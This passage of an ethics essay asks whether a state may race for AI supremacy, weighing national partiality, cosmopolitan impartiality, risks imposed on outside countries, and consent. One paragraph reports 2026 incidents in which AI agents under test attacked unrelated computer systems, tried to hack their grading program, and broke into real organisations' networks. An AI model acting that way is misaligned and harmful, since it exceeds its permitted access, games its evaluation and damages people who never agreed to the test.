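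Miller draws the line in much the same place. A government may give extra weight to its own citizens when it decides whom to assist or whom to protect from wrongdoing by others. But when it decides whether to violate basic rights, it must treat foreigners and citizens alike, however much its citizens would benefit. So even the leading defender of national partiality would let a government reserve the first supplies of an AI-designed drug for its own hospitals, but not test the drug on unwilling foreigners.

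People who reject almost every other duty to foreigners usually accept a duty not to harm them. *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* uses the term "minimalism" for a family of views on which people owe the foreign poor little or no positive help, though even the most extreme minimalists accept the duty not to harm. It suggests that minimalism may be the most common position among the American public and its leaders.

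Pogge builds his whole case on the duty not to harm. As Satz (2005) explains, he holds that this duty applies to everyone and is stronger than duties to aid. He then argues that rich countries harm the poor by imposing a world economic order that foreseeably causes severe poverty and that they could have designed differently. Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, objects to the step from what states do to what their individual citizens are responsible for. That is a fair objection to blaming an American voter or a German shop assistant for global poverty. It would not help a government that decided to race for AI supremacy, since the decision would be the government's own.

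The law sometimes restricts what a government may do to foreigners more than what it may do to its own citizens. Goodin notes that a government may conscript its citizens but not foreigners, and may divert a river to the disadvantage of its own people downstream but not of people across the border. When he wrote, American law capped liability for a civilian nuclear accident at $560 million. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had melted down as Chernobyl did and polluted Canada, Goodin says, international law would not have allowed that cap to apply to Canadian victims.

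A natural explanation is that compatriots share in the benefits of the schemes that burden them. Americans who lived near a reactor also used the electricity, and they could vote for people who would change the law. Likewise, a government might ask its own citizens to accept some danger from an AI project meant to protect them, but it cannot justify the danger to Kenyans in the same way unless the project also protects Kenya. When a policy imposes danger, foreigners may therefore have a stronger complaint than citizens, which is the reverse of what national partiality suggests.

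Partiality may also apply to some goods and not to others. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that some relationships give people reasons to favour each other only in certain settings, and that nationality is one of them. Colleagues, for example, may have reason to help each other at work but not to rescue each other first from a burning hotel. If nationality is like this, sharing a pension system could justify giving fellow citizens priority in pensions but not in protection from AI.

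### On which side does supremacy fall?

The case for racing assumes that one country's decisive strategic advantage would make others less secure, which is also an objection to winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that an opposing state with such an advantage would be a grave threat to national security even if it did not use the advantage to spread tyranny. Americans who accept this about China should accept that an American advantage would threaten China, and also Brazil, India and every other country. This makes a decisive advantage different from a new drug, which can go first to one country's patients without making anyone abroad sicker.

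A nationalist can answer that self-defence is not harm. John Rawls included a right of self-defence among his eight principles for relations between peoples, and no plausible morality requires a country to stay weak so that its neighbours can feel strong. When a country secures its computer networks, foreign spies lose an opportunity but have no right to complain. The nationalist argues that a country seeking supremacy in AI likewise attacks nobody, and that its rivals lose only the ability to threaten it.

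Self-defence is a good reason to keep up with rivals in AI, but a decisive advantage would also take away other countries' power to defend themselves. Self-defence can justify force against an attacker, but most of these countries, including Brazil and Kenya, threaten no one. The first principle in Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* also requires respect for the freedom and independence of other peoples.

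The nationalist might say that Brazil would lose nothing, because if America did not dominate it, China would. Whether American supremacy harms Brazil depends on the comparison. Brazil would be worse off than it is today, when no single state can do as it likes with the whole world, but it may be no worse off than in a future in which China was certain to win. Pogge, writing about poverty, uses a third standard, which is how people would fare under a just global order. By that standard Brazil is clearly worse off, unless a just order would give one country power over all the others. The nationalist's defence therefore depends on the second comparison, and with it the claim that somebody is bound to achieve supremacy. If that claim were true, the case for pursuing supremacy would rest mostly on it and little on partiality towards one's own citizens.

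A bid for supremacy thus counts mainly as harming foreigners, at least those in countries outside the race. McMahan's history of the family suggests that people can care intensely for their own without seeking supremacy. Aristocratic families once competed for territory and political power and believed themselves superior to everyone else. Modern families have mostly given this up, yet parents are as devoted to their children as ever. McMahan hopes that nations can change in the same way.

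### A worked example

Suppose a country of 340 million people, in a world of 8.2 billion, can race for advanced AI. Racing would raise everyone's risk of death by 1 percentage point, at home and abroad, and cut the country's risk of foreign domination by 10 points. The populations are roughly those of the United States and the world, but the risk figures are invented. Let *d* be how bad living under foreign domination is compared with dying, so that *d* = 0.5 means half as bad.

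If we count only compatriots, racing causes 3.4 million expected deaths (1% of 340 million) and spares an expected 34 million people from domination. Racing is then worth doing if domination is at least 0.1 times as bad as death (*d* ≥ 3.4/34). If we count everyone equally, the benefit is the same but the expected deaths rise to 82 million, so domination would have to be at least about 2.4 times as bad as death (*d* ≥ 82/34).

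Between these extremes, let a compatriot count *w* times as much as a foreigner. There are about 23.1 foreigners for each compatriot, so racing pays when

*d* ≥ 0.1 × (1 + 23.1/*w*).

| How much a compatriot counts | How bad domination must be for racing to pay (death = 1) |
|---|---|
| Only compatriots count | 0.1 |
| 100 times a foreigner | 0.12 |
| 10 times a foreigner | 0.33 |
| 2.6 times a foreigner | 1 |
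| The same as a foreigner | 2.4 |

Leaving foreigners out makes racing about 24 times easier to justify, because they are 96% of the people who might die. Two people could therefore agree on every risk, and on how bad domination is, and still disagree about racing because one of them has left foreigners out without saying so. Even fairly strong partiality does not necessarily justify racing. Someone who gives one compatriot as much weight as ten foreigners, and thinks foreign domination is a quarter as bad as death, should still refuse to race.

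The example leaves out what happens to the rival. Suppose racing can save the country from domination only by letting it dominate its rival, which has 1.4 billion people. If everyone counts equally, racing is never worthwhile, however bad domination is, because it subjects about four people to domination for every one it spares. If a compatriot counts ten times as much as a foreigner, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.56.

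Benefits to foreigners would make racing easier to justify. If racing cut everyone's risk of domination by 10 points, the threshold would be 0.1 whatever weight compatriots had, and a government could defend racing without appealing to partiality. But it would have to show that its victory would leave the rest of the world freer. The example also counts only people now alive. If the extra 1 point is a chance that everybody dies at once, racing also endangers all later generations and is much harder to justify.

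Rights are the most serious omission. Many people would forgive a government for rescuing one of its citizens instead of nine foreigners, but hardly anyone would forgive it for killing nine foreigners to save one citizen. Yet counting a compatriot ten times as much as a foreigner would justify both. Someone could accept a weight of ten for rescues and still reject the table as a guide to racing, because the government would help to cause the deaths in it. Racing creates only a risk of death, and drivers also impose small risks on other people. But most of those people use the roads themselves, whereas the foreigners in this example gain nothing from the race and have never agreed to it.

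## Can a state seek decisive power and still treat all people as equals?

Beitz's "moral cosmopolitanism" requires only that anyone choosing a policy or an institution consider impartially the claims of every person affected. A cosmopolitan would therefore reject any calculation that left foreigners out, because on this view a Kenyan's death counts exactly as much as an American's. Beitz distinguishes this view from two others that are also called cosmopolitanism. One holds that a world authority should stand above states, and the other that people should think of themselves as citizens of the world, as the Greek philosopher Diogenes did. Moral cosmopolitanism doesn't require either of these, or the abolition of countries.

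A moral cosmopolitan can therefore support a world of separate states and accept that people care most about their own families and countries. Goodin's argument that borders divide up the work of protecting people is cosmopolitan in this sense. A moral cosmopolitan could even accept one supremely powerful state, if that were best for people everywhere, but not a defence of AI supremacy that considers only one country's citizens.

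### Choosing without knowing one's country

John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair rules for a society are the ones people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. Someone who might turn out to be a slave, for example, would not choose to allow slavery. Rawls applied this method to one country at a time. For relations between countries, he imagined a second meeting, of representatives who do not know their own nations' circumstances. He expected them to choose familiar principles, such as self-determination, non-intervention and keeping treaties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many commentators found this two-stage approach inconsistent, because a person's country is as morally arbitrary as the other things the veil hides.

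Beitz imagines everyone in the world in a single meeting, with their citizenship hidden from them as well. Pogge writes in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* that he, David Richards, Thomas Scanlon and Brian Barry have considered versions of the same idea. Beitz argues that trade, investment and international institutions already shape people's lives across borders, much as a national economy does within them. He was writing about income and natural resources, but the argument extends naturally to AI supremacy, since a state with a decisive strategic advantage could affect foreigners' lives far more than any trade rule does.

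Suppose the people behind the veil must either allow states to seek supremacy or forbid it. Each of them would have about a 4% chance of being American and a 17% chance of being Chinese, so whether the United States or China won, most of them would live under a foreign power that they could neither vote out nor resist. Rawls thought that people in this position would guard against the worst outcome because their choice binds them for life, and this favours forbidding the pursuit of supremacy. Someone more willing to gamble might accept a supreme state that promised to cure diseases and rule mildly, but would first want to know whether several competing states could find the same cures.

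This argument is weaker if some state might ignore a ban, because a worldwide tyranny would then be possible under either rule. The people behind the veil could no longer choose between the rules just by guarding against the worst outcome, and would have to compare probabilities.

Rawls himself rejected the single global meeting. In *Rawls and the Global Original Position*, Chen (2023) finds two main objections in his work, that it would lead liberal countries to reshape all the others in their own image and that it treats everyone as a free and equal individual, an idea some societies do not share. Chen replies that people can accept the procedure without accepting every principle derived from it, and that the constitutions of the most influential countries, across different civilisations, already imply the idea of free and equal persons. Constitutions are weak evidence of what people believe,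 since many governments ignore their own. This dispute matters less for supremacy than for income, because under Rawls's version too, representatives who did not know their own nation's strength would be unlikely to let one nation gain power over all the rest.

Barry thought that rich countries have little to gain from cooperating with poor ones, so mutual benefit cannot be the basis of justice between them. A state with a decisive advantage would be the extreme case, because it might need nothing from anyone. Beitz answers that mutual benefit is the wrong basis for justice, within countries as well as between them, because it favours whoever is already ahead. In his view, fair terms are those that people would accept as equals, without knowing who held the stronger position.

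### The reversal test

A simpler test is to swap the countries and ask whether China may seek a decisive advantage over the United States if the United States may seek one over China. Treasury Secretary Bessent has in effect said no. Only one state can hold such an advantage, so a state that accepted a rule letting every state pursue it would be accepting the risk that another state would dominate it.

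Seeking supremacy is not unfair merely because only one state can win. Only one runner can win an Olympic final, and the others do not complain about rules that let everyone try, because they chose to enter, keep all their rights if they lose, and can come back in four years. Most countries never entered the contest for supremacy, and a country that lost it might never get another chance. An ordinary lead in AI is more like the Olympic final, because the losers keep their independence and can try again.

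A government might try to pass the test by narrowing the rule so that only liberal democracies may seek supremacy. It would then have to accept a French or Japanese bid as readily as its own. If the United States would resist French supremacy, its case for its own bid relies on something other than the merits of democracy. Whether a democratic winner would be better for everyone is a separate question.

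In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that every state, or its ruler, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world. Kant thought separate states were better than one universal monarchy, even though they are always at risk of war, because laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He argued that a world monarchy would therefore become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He hoped instead for peace through a balance between states in lively competition.

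Kant's prediction that a world monarchy would collapse may not hold for a state with advanced AI, which could watch and police distant territories without relying on officials there. He would then have one less reason to oppose a world monarchy, but its despotism would be more dangerous because it might last. His objection applies less directly to a supreme state that left other governments in place.

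Kant also proposed a test of publicity, under which a policy is unjust if announcing it would defeat it by uniting everyone against it. A secret bid for supremacy would fail this test. But Kant saw that passing it proves little, because a strong enough state can announce its plans without fear. The White House's openness in calling for "unchallenged" technological dominance is therefore no evidence that the aim is just.

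### Whose gains are they?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One reason is that everyone would bear the risk of a disaster, so everyone should share in the benefits. Another is that the gains could be so large that the winner could share them and still be enormously rich.

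Beitz's work on natural resources suggests a further reason. He argues that a pianist's talent is part of who she is, but the diamonds under her garden are not, and nobody has a special claim to them before someone takes them. He also says that cooperating to use the sea and outer space would create new wealth that no nation had a prior claim to. Advanced AI fits neither comparison exactly. Engineers have to make it, so they and the people who pay them have a claim to some reward, as do the many foreigners whose work and writing went into it.

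In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Pope Leo XIV (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the Catholic doctrine that God gave the earth's goods to all people. He accepts private property but holds that it must serve this common purpose. He counts patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data among these goods, and objects when a few hold them without sharing them adequately.

However, a state could gain a decisive advantage and still share the gains by sending a generous payment to every person on earth. Bostrom's common good principle would allow this, because it concerns who should benefit, not who may build the system. Yet the recipients would have no way to make the state keep paying if it changed its mind. The principle therefore limits what the state may keep, but the case against seeking supremacy at all has to rest on the veil of ignorance and the reversal test.

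### When an impartial judge might back a winner

Impartiality can also support a bid for supremacy. If some state will gain a decisive advantage whatever anyone does, someone who counts everyone equally should want the winner to be the state that would do the least harm. If that state held back on principle, people everywhere could end up under a worse ruler. Beitz leaves some room for this argument, because he allows that people may have to weigh costs and benefits in radically unjust conditions.

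The argument has to compare racing with holding back, and must count harm to everyone equally. Take a world with no supreme state as the baseline. Let *a* be the harm if the racing state becomes supreme, *b* the harm if its rival does, and *c* the harm of a catastrophe. Racing is then better for the world only if

(fall in the rival's chance × *b*) > (rise in one's own chance × *a*) + (rise in the chance of catastrophe × *c*).

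Advocates of racing often argue only that their own country's supremacy would do less harm (*a*) than a rival's (*b*). That argument is enough only if some country is bound to win and racing adds no risk of catastrophe. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the harm is 1 for the rival's supremacy, 0.25 for one's own and 5 for a catastrophe.

| | Own supremacy | Rival's supremacy | Catastrophe | Nobody supreme | Expected harm |
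|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A winner is certain unless disaster strikes: hold back | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0% | 0.98 |
| A winner is certain unless disaster strikes: race | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.95 |
| A balance of power is possible: hold back | 5% | 20% | 5% | 70% | 0.46 |
| A balance of power is possible: race | 45% | 10% | 10% | 35% | 0.71 |

If a winner is practically certain, racing is slightly better for the world, but only if the racing state's supremacy would be less than a third as bad as its rival's, because racing doubles the chance of catastrophe. If a balance of power is possible, holding back is much better, although racing would still halve the rival's chance of winning. Racing would then be worse even if the state's supremacy did no harm, and could be justified only if the world would be considerably better off under that state than with no state supreme.

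The impartial argument might also favor another country as the least bad winner, and an American who accepted the argument would then have to help that country win. Or it might favor a group of states, if the group would be less dangerous than any one of them. And a government is hardly impartial when it judges whether it would be the least bad winner itself.

### What cosmopolitans have said about AI

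The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is one of the best-known calls for restraint. Bloomberg Law reported it on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

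The Statement is cosmopolitan only in a loose sense. Its single sentence makes no exception for any country, so a prohibition on those terms would bind the United States and China alike. But it does not mention supremacy or equality, and a nationalist who feared only losing control of the technology could sign it. It also leaves open whose buy-in is needed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the institute complaining that developers have not been "asking humanity if this is OK" and adding, "We did". The institute's accompanying poll covered only Americans, 64% of whom wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so if the rest of the world has a claim to be asked, the poll does not meet it.

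Leo XIV writes much more directly about power between nations. He calls any plan to "eliminate or subjugate a nation" gravely immoral. He describes a "culture of power", in which the ability to dominate tends to determine priorities and the common good of humanity becomes secondary. He criticises both the powers that want to keep their supremacy and those that want to seize it. He says AI must be "disarmed", which means freeing it from a race for ever more powerful algorithms in pursuit of geopolitical or commercial dominance, and rejecting the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern".

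These passages come close to condemning AI supremacy, but they do not settle every case. A government might say it wants the power to resist subjugation and has no plan to subjugate anyone. The pope still allows self-defence "in the strictest sense", which would more easily justify keeping up with a rival than overpowering the whole world. He is at least as worried about companies as about states, since he thinks private, often transnational, firms now drive most AI development. He warns that a "more moral AI" is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral.

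The United Nations has taken a more limited position. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-sponsored resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Members agreed to help close the gap between rich and poor countries, but the resolution covers only non-military uses. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report published later that year by a UN advisory body, found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives. That finding supports a claim to be included in decisions about AI, but it does not amount to a UN position against supremacy. The UN Charter affirms that states are sovereign equals and forbids them to threaten or use force against one another's independence, but it does not forbid a state to become strong enough to do so.

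### Who would act for humanity?

Beitz argues that states can carry out cosmopolitan duties and are often better placed to do so than individuals, even though states' duties come from what people owe one another. This is a reply to the objection that such duties are empty because humanity, unlike the United States or China, has no government, army or AI laboratory to carry them out. A duty not to dominate others also requires no world government, just as a factory owner can stop polluting a river without an organisation that represents everyone downstream.

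It is harder to find an agent for positive tasks, such as running a superintelligent system for everyone's benefit. Beitz argues that an ideal fails only if the obstacles to it can never change, not just because the necessary institutions are missing today. That is a fair defence of a long-term goal, but it is less help to a government that expects advanced AI within a few years and has to act before such institutions exist.

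Hobbes argued that restraint is also risky without a common authority. Beitz thought the risk was milder between countries, because a state that gives up some wealth risks only falling behind. With AI supremacy, the danger is closer to the one Hobbes described, because a state that trusted the wrong rival could lose its independence for good. A government may therefore insist on ways to check that its rivals are complying. Leo XIV similarly recommends a "healthy realism" that seeks "verifiable guarantees" and patient negotiation.

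Another objection is that global bodies include autocracies. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, and many of those votes belong to rulers who were not freely elected. An elected government may reasonably deny that such a body represents humanity. But if the Chinese government does not represent China's 1.4 billion people, that does not mean the US government does. Beitz holds that states matter only because of the people who live in them, so people under a dictator have the same moral claims as anyone else, and their lack of a vote at home gives no foreign government authority over them.

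The strength of this objection depends on what the global body would do. An agreement not to seek supremacy has to include the autocracies, because they are among the states it must restrain. The United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union without thinking its government legitimate, and relied on inspections and satellites more than on Soviet goodwill. A global body that itself held decisive power would be far more worrying, since a group of autocracies might capture it and nobody outside could then resist. Kant opposed uniting all states under one superior power for a similar reason, and preferred a federation that kept them separate. People who count everyone equally therefore have good reason to prefer a world in which nobody, not even the United Nations, holds such power.

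## May a state impose the risks of an AI race on countries that take no part?

A race for AI supremacy could harm other countries even if nobody won it. About four in five people live outside the United States and China. Some of their countries still have a part in the race, since Taiwan makes the chips and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Most, though, are non-participants, meaning countries and people who bear the race's effects without taking part or having a say in it.

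### How the danger reaches outsiders

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers for a superpower in an AI race: it may lose, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. They write mainly for the superpowers, but war and loss of control would also affect countries that take no part in the race.

Military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a government that feared responding too slowly might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. AI strength is harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments could both go to war expecting to win. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival would have reason to attack a state's superintelligence project. Rendall and colleagues doubt that officials will order such an attack while superintelligence still sounds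 to them like science fiction, but think a race would make a war over Taiwan more likely.

A nuclear war would cause hunger in neutral countries. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, but India and Pakistan have fewer still, and they estimated that a war between those two countries could kill more than two billion people.

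Losing control of an advanced AI system would endanger every country, including those outside the race. A system with goals its designers never intended could harm people without hostility, by using resources they need. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builders of a dam, who flood an anthill although they have nothing against ants. They think racing makes loss of control more likely because it takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. The least careful developer may then determine the outcome for everyone. They accept that the danger is uncertain, and cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

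In 2026, AI systems under test harmed outsiders on a small scale. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. People call this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic, Amodei's own company, disclosed four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its staff had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. One model put a malicious package in a public software repository. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their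 own models.

These were mistakes by companies, not states, and they do not prove that racing makes such mistakes more common. But the organisations the agents attacked had never agreed to take part in a test. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Damage on that scale would spread beyond the country that ran the test.

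### Counting expected deaths

One way to judge a risky policy is by its expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. By this standard, a state may race if the expected benefits to the world exceed the expected harms.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A drawbridge ahead starts to rise, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström, a mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether OpenAI should release GPT-5.

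Häggström admits that the cases differ. Nobody has a reliable figure for the danger of a new AI model. GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. The driver also asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost nobody. Häggström thinks all these differences oblige Altman to be even more careful than the driver. He is clearly right about the failure to ask, but less clearly right about the stakes, since the possible benefits are larger too. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on his paper, and no catastrophe followed. That hardly refutes him, because a driver who gets through safely was still wrong to take the risk.

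Häggström does not demand zero risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 10⁻³⁰ he would not object, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global disaster. (A driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.) But at one in a million, a release that might kill everyone has an expected toll of

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 deaths,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product.

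He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to strange conclusions, as in Pascal's wager, where even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The conclusions become stranger when the harms include the loss of future generations. With Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ people yet to live on Earth, the same one-in-a-million risk has an expected toll of 10 billion, more than everyone now alive. Häggström has some sympathy for such reasoning but considers it "an impractical detour" when the people in danger include the reader.

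Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that scholars of human extinction use expected value where it is least reliable, because nobody knows the probabilities and the numbers make guesswork look objective. The guesses vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Both figures describe the danger from AI as a whole, and a racing state is responsible only for the risk that racing adds. But if racing added even 0.05 percentage points to the probability of extinction, a hundredth of the median estimate, the expected toll would be about four million deaths.

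Some people prefer to set a limit on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. His own is 2%, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save it. Häggström gives no figure for his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

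Häggström also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. After 35 releases it is about 49%, so extinction is more likely than survival. Aaronson's 2% was for continued AI development as a whole, so Häggström is objecting only to a misuse of the number. Real releases are not independent, since a model much like one that proved safe is probably safe too. Still, keeping the total under 2% over 35 releases would mean allowing each one a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. A race makes this harder, because the limit has to cover every racer. If Washington and Beijing each allow themselves 2%, the rest of the world faces a risk of nearly 4%.

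Expected value also takes no notice of who gains and who bears the danger, or of any rights that foreigners have.

### A right not to be put at risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. If any chance were enough, nobody could drive a car or light a fire. If only actual harm counted, a man could play Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger and do no wrong as long as the gun did not fire. Nozick saw that any cut-off between these extremes would be hard to justify, and he did not find one that he could defend.

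John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that people have a right against being put at risk, because risk can reduce their freedom even when it never turns into harm. Someone who hides a trap on a path takes away a safe way home from everyone who walks there, even those who step over the trap. A race for superintelligence would do this on a larger scale. People can sometimes move away from a nuclear reactor, but not out of range of an AI system that has escaped human control.

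A sceptic might reply that a Kenyan who never hears of the race or suffers from it has lost nothing she would notice. That may be true, but it is also true of the sleeping stranger. The harder problem for Oberdiek is that every driver also makes other people slightly less safe, so the right cannot forbid all risks. He thinks the permissible risks are those that can be justified to each person exposed to them.

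### Justifying the risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives the best-known account of that kind of justification. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. On his view, we have to compare people's objections one by one and not add them together, so a small benefit to each of 340 million Americans cannot outweigh one Kenyan's objection to being killed. But Americans may have a serious objection to restraint if it would leave them under a foreign dictatorship. Anyone applying the theory then has to compare the Kenyan's risk of death with an American's risk of subjection.

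Whether it is permissible to impose a risk can depend on whether people object to their chances or to what finally happens to them. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection, and otherwise fail. About 1,000 children would die if doctors used the second vaccine, and death is a worse loss than a paralysed leg. But Frick thinks the doctors may use it because, before anyone knows who will die, it is the better choice for every child.

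Frick's test is fairly generous to people who impose risks, but a race might still fail it. To pass, the race would have to improve each outsider's prospects. An 80-year-old Kenyan with heart disease might want AI-designed medicine as soon as possible, whatever the danger. Her healthy 10-year-old granddaughter has much more to lose and can wait for the medicine, so she could reject the race even if her grandmother welcomed it.

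In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. He allows exceptions only where the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage, so good prospects alone are not enough. Road traffic comes close to meeting this condition, since most of the people it endangers also use the roads. But a Kenyan exposes no American to a danger comparable to that of an AI race between two superpowers, and has no assured share in what the winner gains, so such a race does not come close.

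An American official might answer that the exchange includes more than AI, since other countries already benefit from American medicine, trade and protection. That answer is reasonable for Japan, which has a defence treaty with the United States, but much less so for a country that has neither asked for American protection nor received it. And past favours do not usually entitle anyone to endanger the recipient's life. A race could pass Frick's test but fail Hansson's if it slightly improved every Kenyan's prospects while giving nearly all the gains to the racing countries.

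### Who could consent?

Consent would answer most of these objections. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports prominent researchers' argument that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. Under the medical principle of informed consent, a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses.

Häggström concedes that the requirement of informed consent does not transfer to projects that affect everyone. If everyone had to agree, any one person could veto a project, and the technological progress that created so much wealth would stop. Without a veto, as Hansson points out, individuals could not opt out, so it would be wrong to speak of informed consent. Häggström may concede more than necessary, because a rule could require consent only for grave risks and exempt projects such as railways and dams. But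 even under that rule, one person's refusal could deprive eight billion others of a cure for cancer.

His alternative is "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would need well-informed voters and election campaigns centred on AI risk. He wrote in 2025 that neither existed. A poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, suggests that there were still no such campaigns. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

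An American election, like the Future of Life Institute's American poll, would leave out most of the people at risk. Collective consent can justify the risk to Kenyans only if the collective includes them, because everybody affected by a decision should have a say in it. Cremer and Kemp suggest assemblies where citizens from around the world could discuss the futures they want. They argue that policies meant to reduce the risk of extinction should wait until ordinary citizens approve them, since these citizens "will be the ones who will bear this risk". That argument applies at least as strongly to a policy that increases the risk.

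Even a worldwide majority vote would not amount to consent. Children and future generations would have no vote. The losers in most votes can hope to reverse the result, but human extinction would be irreversible. Loss of control over AI might be just as permanent, even if it killed nobody. Rost notes that people can safely delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor them and take the power back, which may be impossible with a system far more intelligent than humans.

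Collective consent is therefore better as a minimum requirement than as a full justification. If most of the world voted against the race, a state that went ahead would know that it was acting against the will of the people it endangered. Majority approval would show that the race was not simply one country's imposition on the others, but the state would still owe something to those who had voted against it.

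### What people say they would accept

Researchers have rarely surveyed people outside the racing countries on this question. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept a delay of 50 years.

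The first answer is remarkable because a 1% risk of death shortens the expected life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left by less than five months, and the offer was 20 years. The people who refused were plainly not trying to maximize their life expectancy. They may have doubted the offer, cared about their children and everybody else's, or felt that nobody should make such a bet. Any of these would also be a reason to object to a race.

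A broader question produced a similar majority. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Australians to weigh AI's potential benefits against its risks. It found that 64% thought the risks outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite, compared with 52% and 45% in 2024. The question did not mention catastrophe or a race, so some respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs or faked videos.

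The firm Public First polled Americans online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. Slightly more respondents would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safer AI (43%) than would take the risk to keep America's lead (37%), according to *大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The remaining fifth took neither side.

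Americans agree far more on poll questions that leave out foreign rivals. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of American adults would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Given four options on pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 Americans considered keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important task for the government, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

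Many Americans do not reject AI outright. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) sums up that poll as a wish to slow development "but not stop it". So a government that races cannot easily claim that its own people have accepted the risk, let alone that Kenyans or Brazilians have, since none of these surveys included them.

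### What earlier cases established

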